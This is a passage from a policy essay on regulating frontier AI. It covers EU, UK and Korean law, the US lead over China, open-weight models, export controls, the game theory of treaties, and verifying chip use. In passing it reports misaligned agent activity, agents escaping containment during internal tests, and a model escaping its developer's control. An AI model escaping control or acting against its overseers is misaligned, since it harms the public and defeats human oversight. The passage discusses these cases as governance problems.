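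The penalties are tiny, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every half minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, and some legislators wanted to delay the duties by three years. Korean companies also worried that officials would enforce the law against them but not against foreign rivals, which is another example of the willingness claim.

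| | European Union | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier law in force | Since August 2025 | None | Since January 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | None | 10^26 operations, with other criteria |
| Largest fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | None | About $20,000 |
| Main obstacle | Fear of falling behind and of US retaliation; few enforcement staff; exemption for testing | Fear of losing American investment | Fear of holding back Korean companies; little power over foreign ones |

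### Worldwide changes and local ones

European law has sometimes changed what AI companies offer everywhere. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Within a month OpenAI let all its users turn off their chat history, which also kept their conversations out of training, though it may have planned this anyway. It also made two changes that were only regional, giving people in Europe a form to object to the use of their personal data in training and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

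Meta limited its response to the EU. In 2024 it said it would keep its image-and-text models out of the EU, and it later wrote the exclusion into their licences. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, grants no rights to those models to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. Data protection law was probably a bigger reason for this than the AI Act.

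It is harder to find a frontier developer that trains its models differently because of the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the code required signatories to have them. The Act's clearest worldwide effect so far is on what companies tell regulators. OpenAI told European regulators about an accident in its internal tests, and the Commission is now questioning two American companies about how they contain their agents. If the questioning leads either company to isolate its agents better, that would almost certainly protect people outside Europe too.

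### Did developers have to agree?

Europe's experience is strong evidence against the unqualified claim that broad regulation can't pass without broad support from developers. Meta rejected the EU's code of practice, xAI rejected most of it, and several other developers had lobbied against the AI Act's rules for models, but the Act binds them all. The EU also kept the model rules when it postponed others.

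Developers still influenced the law that passed. European companies with sympathetic governments had far more influence than the much larger OpenAI. Mistral was less than a year old when France backed it in 2023, and France and its two partners needed one more country to block the law. Government support seems to matter more to a developer's influence than size or money. Industry also helped write the code, which contains few commitments that the most careful developers had not already made.

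Europe is a poor guide to what Congress can do, because most frontier developers are foreign companies there, with few European workers or voters to defend them. European legislators could regulate them without risking an industry at home, whereas Congress would be regulating domestic companies. Britain's bill stalled before any legislator could vote on it, partly because ministers feared how the US government would react. For countries outside the United States, the US government's consent may matter more than the developers' consent.

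## Can rules reach developers in China and models that anyone can download?

Congress could bind every frontier developer in the United States and still leave out the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The strongest objection to national rules is that these companies would keep developing frontier models while American companies waited, and would eventually overtake them. The world would then get the same dangerous systems a little later, from developers that American inspectors can't visit. Open-weight models cause a related problem, because a new law can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

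### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei accepts much of this objection. In his September essay, as quoted by Berkowitz, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to "pull ahead".

Suppose American developers lead by eight months, and a rule adds two months to each generation of their models. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks to six months after one generation and disappears after four. If the rule adds three months instead, the lead shrinks to two months after the second generation and disappears during the third.

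The total delay is eight months in either case. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but an eight-month lead is too short for that. His plan needs either a longer lead, which is one reason he wants to keep advanced chips out of China, or an agreement with China, which is the plan's third step.

Some rules use up less of the lead than the example suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using any American model improvement for research, starting in January 2027. The total delay across all model generations would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. An eight-month lead would cover both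 delays with at least three months to spare, but a three-month lead would be too short to cover the delay to white-collar automation.

The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland suspects that figure is slightly too low.

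### How long the lead is

A Commerce Department analysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best American models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Newer Chinese models are closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a public closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model became available to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

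Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the software tasks each can finish. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks hacking ability, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

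| Models compared with the closed frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Commerce Department, in Axios |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| Open models on long software tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

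These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to measure the gap across several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. A large difference in scores can also correspond to a lag of only a few months. In July, British and American officials published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Less than four months later, the weights of Kimi K3's successor were released, and AISI found that the new model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June.

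All these comparisons use publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Eight months now looks like an overestimate of the lead on public models. If the lead is three months, a rule that added two months to each generation of American models would put Chinese developers ahead during the second generation.

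### Whether rivals would keep their pace

Chinese developers might also slow down, because they would have less American work to copy. If each month of delay for American developers delayed Chinese developers by half a month, an eight-month lead would last five to eight generations instead of three or four. Copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake, because a developer in the lead has nobody ahead to copy.

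Theft could also erase the lead, even without a slowdown. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that a lead is illusory if a foreign government can steal the weights overnight, and that American developers are not on track to prevent a determined state from stealing them. Parrack would use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

Parrack thinks the more important American advantage is computing power, and he estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American developer that had used up its lead might therefore regain it.

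The American advantage in computing power matters even if research speeds stay equal. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI for businesses and the military, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If the Chinese government pooled all its companies' chips, the gap between individual developers would narrow. But if five American companies split the nine units evenly, each would still have 1.8 times as much as the pooled Chinese project.

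All this depends on China not getting many more advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In September, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of both to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. American policy has been less consistent. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

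A law that slows American developers therefore depends on export controls in a way that a reporting rule does not. If Congress passed a law to slow American developers while the president approved large chip sales to China, Chinese developers could catch up both because they had more chips and because their American competitors had slowed down.

### The reply that racing doesn't bring safety

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the premise that a country must choose between rules and security. Abiri argues that governments that drop safety rules to win a race rely on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow development a lot, and that being first makes a country safer.

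Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Giving up safety permanently for a lead of a few months looks like a bad trade, though a lead that short also means that a country that slows down quickly loses it. How much that matters depends on whether AI is about to speed up its own development. If automated research made progress five times as fast, and one country began six months before the other, it would be 30 months of ordinary progress ahead by the time its rival began. People who expect this have good reason to care about even a small lead.

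Abiri's second point relies mainly on evidence from other industries. Studies of environmental rules generally find small effects on competitiveness, and some companies say that clear rules help them work faster. This is more reassuring about testing and incident reports than about a speed limit, which is meant to cause delay. Parrack offers evidence from AI. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have caused little delay overall if it had prevented those setbacks, but nobody knows whether it would have.

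The third point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how long the lead is. An American model that helps a terrorist make a virus, or escapes its developer's control, harms Americans even if China is years behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, Americans might not be able to control it either. Yet he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. An unsafe system that someone else built first could also endanger Americans.

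### What China asks of its own developers

China has required more of its AI developers before release than the United States has of its own, although proponents of the race argument often treat Chinese developers as unregulated. Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. According to a technical standard from February 2024, developers were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and make sure their models refused at least 95% of the questions they should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

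In practice this is a licence to launch, which SB 53 does not require. But many of the questions test whether a model will say something politically unacceptable. The measures also don't apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so a swarm of agents that escaped during internal tests would fall outside them, as it might fall outside the EU's AI Act. China's national *AI Safety Governance Framework* discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance without penalties. Chinese developers are still largely holdouts on the dangers that worry Amodei most.

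China's government could change that quickly. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

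The commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one aim of the controls and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft sets no safety standard, so a model that failed every test for biological weapons risk could still get a licence. Even so, it would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model before it left the country, a power that no American official has under an ordinary statute.

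Moonshot went further than the law requires by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore accepted a small handicap that its rivals did not have, which is evidence against the broadest form of the willingness claim. The safety benefit was also small. Even without the material, the model scored far above its predecessor's 33%, and AISI still found it as capable as Mythos 5.

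### Models that nobody can recall

When a dangerous model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add a filter, ban a customer or switch the model off. As AISI points out, once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. An emergency order of the kind in the FRONTIER Act could make copies illegal in the United States, but it couldn't remove copies in other countries.

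The most effective time to regulate an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Regulators can require tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user has to add the missing knowledge. A determined group can still do that by training the model further on the omitted material.

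After release, governments can regulate the companies that host popular models or rent out the computers to run them. This works better for large models than small ones. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these need 550 gigabytes of memory, or seven of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a server with eight would cost around $250,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang could. Nobody would check a gang that bought its own server, although a cloud company could check who was renting one.

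Rules on closed models still do some good even though open models later catch up, especially where defenders can act quickly. If an open model matches the frontier's hacking skills about five months later, software companies can use that time to find and fix their own flaws with the best closed models. The same five months would help far less against a new virus, because biological defences take much longer to build.

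National law also reaches more open-weight developers than the race argument implies. Amazon and Meta both publish powerful open-weight models and are subject to American law. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The case against restrictions

Mozilla defends open models partly because they serve people who would otherwise go without AI. Its examples include speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants for East African farmers who have no signal. Open models are also cheaper, and AISI agrees that they help people who need to keep data private or to study safety. If three or four companies controlled all the capable models, that would create other dangers.

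A frontier rule would not cover most of these examples, because a model that fits on a phone takes far less computation to train than any current threshold. Mozilla also describes a Swiss national model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, below both Europe's threshold and California's. The argument is stronger against restrictions on Kimi or Ergo, which many businesses could use in place of a more expensive closed model.

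Closed developers have a financial interest in whether rules restrict open models. Cloutier and colleagues say open models can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, and describe fears that cheap open models could destroy the leading companies' profit margins. Commenting on Amodei's September essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

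Nvidia objects to chip controls, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He would rather have the world's developers, including China's, build on American hardware. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to pressure China by withholding chips.

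Nvidia has an obvious interest in those sales, and Parrack's nine-to-one estimate suggests that China had not caught up by October 2026, though Huang could still be right about the longer term. The proposed rules also differ in how much they would hurt Nvidia. Parekh explains that Amodei considered capping the computing power companies use for research, which would directly reduce demand for chips, but now prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards.

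### When a leading country gains from a treaty

If Chinese developers would overtake restrained American ones, the obvious remedy is to restrain both. A hypothetical example shows when this would benefit the leading country. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race worth 100, and its rival has a 20% chance. Each country values both losing and a disaster at zero. The race carries a 20% risk of disaster, which a treaty would cut to 2%.

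If the two race, the leader can expect 64 and its rival 16. A treaty that split the benefits equally would give each an expected 49, so the leader would refuse it unless it thought the race carried a risk above about 39%. But the leader would gain from any treaty that gave it more than about 65% of the benefits, and the rival from any that gave it more than about 16%. Both would therefore gain from a 70–30 split in the leader's favor. A leading country can gain by joining even when it expects to win, as long as the treaty preserves most of its lead.

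The treaty must also deter cheating. Suppose a country that cheats undetected is certain to win, still with a 20% risk of disaster, and that the race resumes at the original odds if inspectors catch it. Under the 70–30 split, inspectors would have to catch the leader at least 71% of the time to make cheating unattractive. They would have to catch the rival about 79% of the time, because it has more to gain by cheating.

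The sides also disagree about how to start negotiations with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios. On that view, a country should extend its lead and then negotiate. Lifland would instead pause American research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead could provide.

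Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that Bessent's approach has a drawback. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", and that the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. In November Amodei did call for talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while restricting trade with each other, so the combination is not absurd, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep them behind.

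### A treaty with the United States and China at its centre

The most detailed proposal is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a council that governed the agreement, and could add other powerful countries. The draft sorts training runs by size:

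| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold. It would rule out new models on the scale of the Swiss national model or DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Because methods can improve in this way, the treaty would also restrict some research into AI algorithms.

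Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Secretly training a prohibited model on that many would be very slow, because 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations. But 16 chips are more than enough to run a model the size of Ergo. The treaty would therefore stop people from training more dangerous models but do little about open ones that already exist.

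An agreement between two countries avoids some of the free-riding that weakened Barrett's ten-country treaties. Neither the United States nor China could stay out and expect the other to carry on alone, so a minimum participation condition requiring both would be believable. Scher and colleagues think the two could then persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. If other countries didn't join, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest one would catch up in a couple of years.

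They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of AI. The draft makes most sense for people who share their belief that companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Someone who puts the danger at 1% might reasonably prefer audits.

### Checking what the chips are doing

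Inspectors can't watch every programmer, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips that few factories can make. The draft treaty would have governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and move them into data centres that inspectors can visit. Inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

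In the longer term, the chips could provide some of this evidence themselves. *Part III* of a study of hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove what an AI chip had done or block it from breaking agreed rules. Neither country would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. They could design one together, or fit two from rival blocs and have the chip lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. Using two processors might raise the cost of security from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

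Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, and a country had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one tampered chip. With 1,600 tampered chips the chance would be 80%, about the level that the invented treaty needed, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training run on thousands of chips, but it is nearly useless against a spy who wants to steal a finished model, because compromising a single device might be enough, as Aarne and Petrie note.

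They conclude that a broad agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but developing secure designs and producing new factories' worth of chips would take years. Inspectors in data centres could start much sooner. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, before either government has decided on any limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown.

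### Smaller agreements

Governments have started with a smaller measure that doesn't bind any developer. After a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praised. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack. Each side can also benefit from the other's reports without trusting its promises about how fast it will develop AI.

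Burnham's proposed global pact on human control of AI has precedents, at least as a statement of principle. China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a year later their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included inspections. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and could host another, but it controls few of the AI chips and only part of one leading developer. To slow anyone down, the pact would need limits that inspectors could check, and the United States and China would both have to let the inspectors in.
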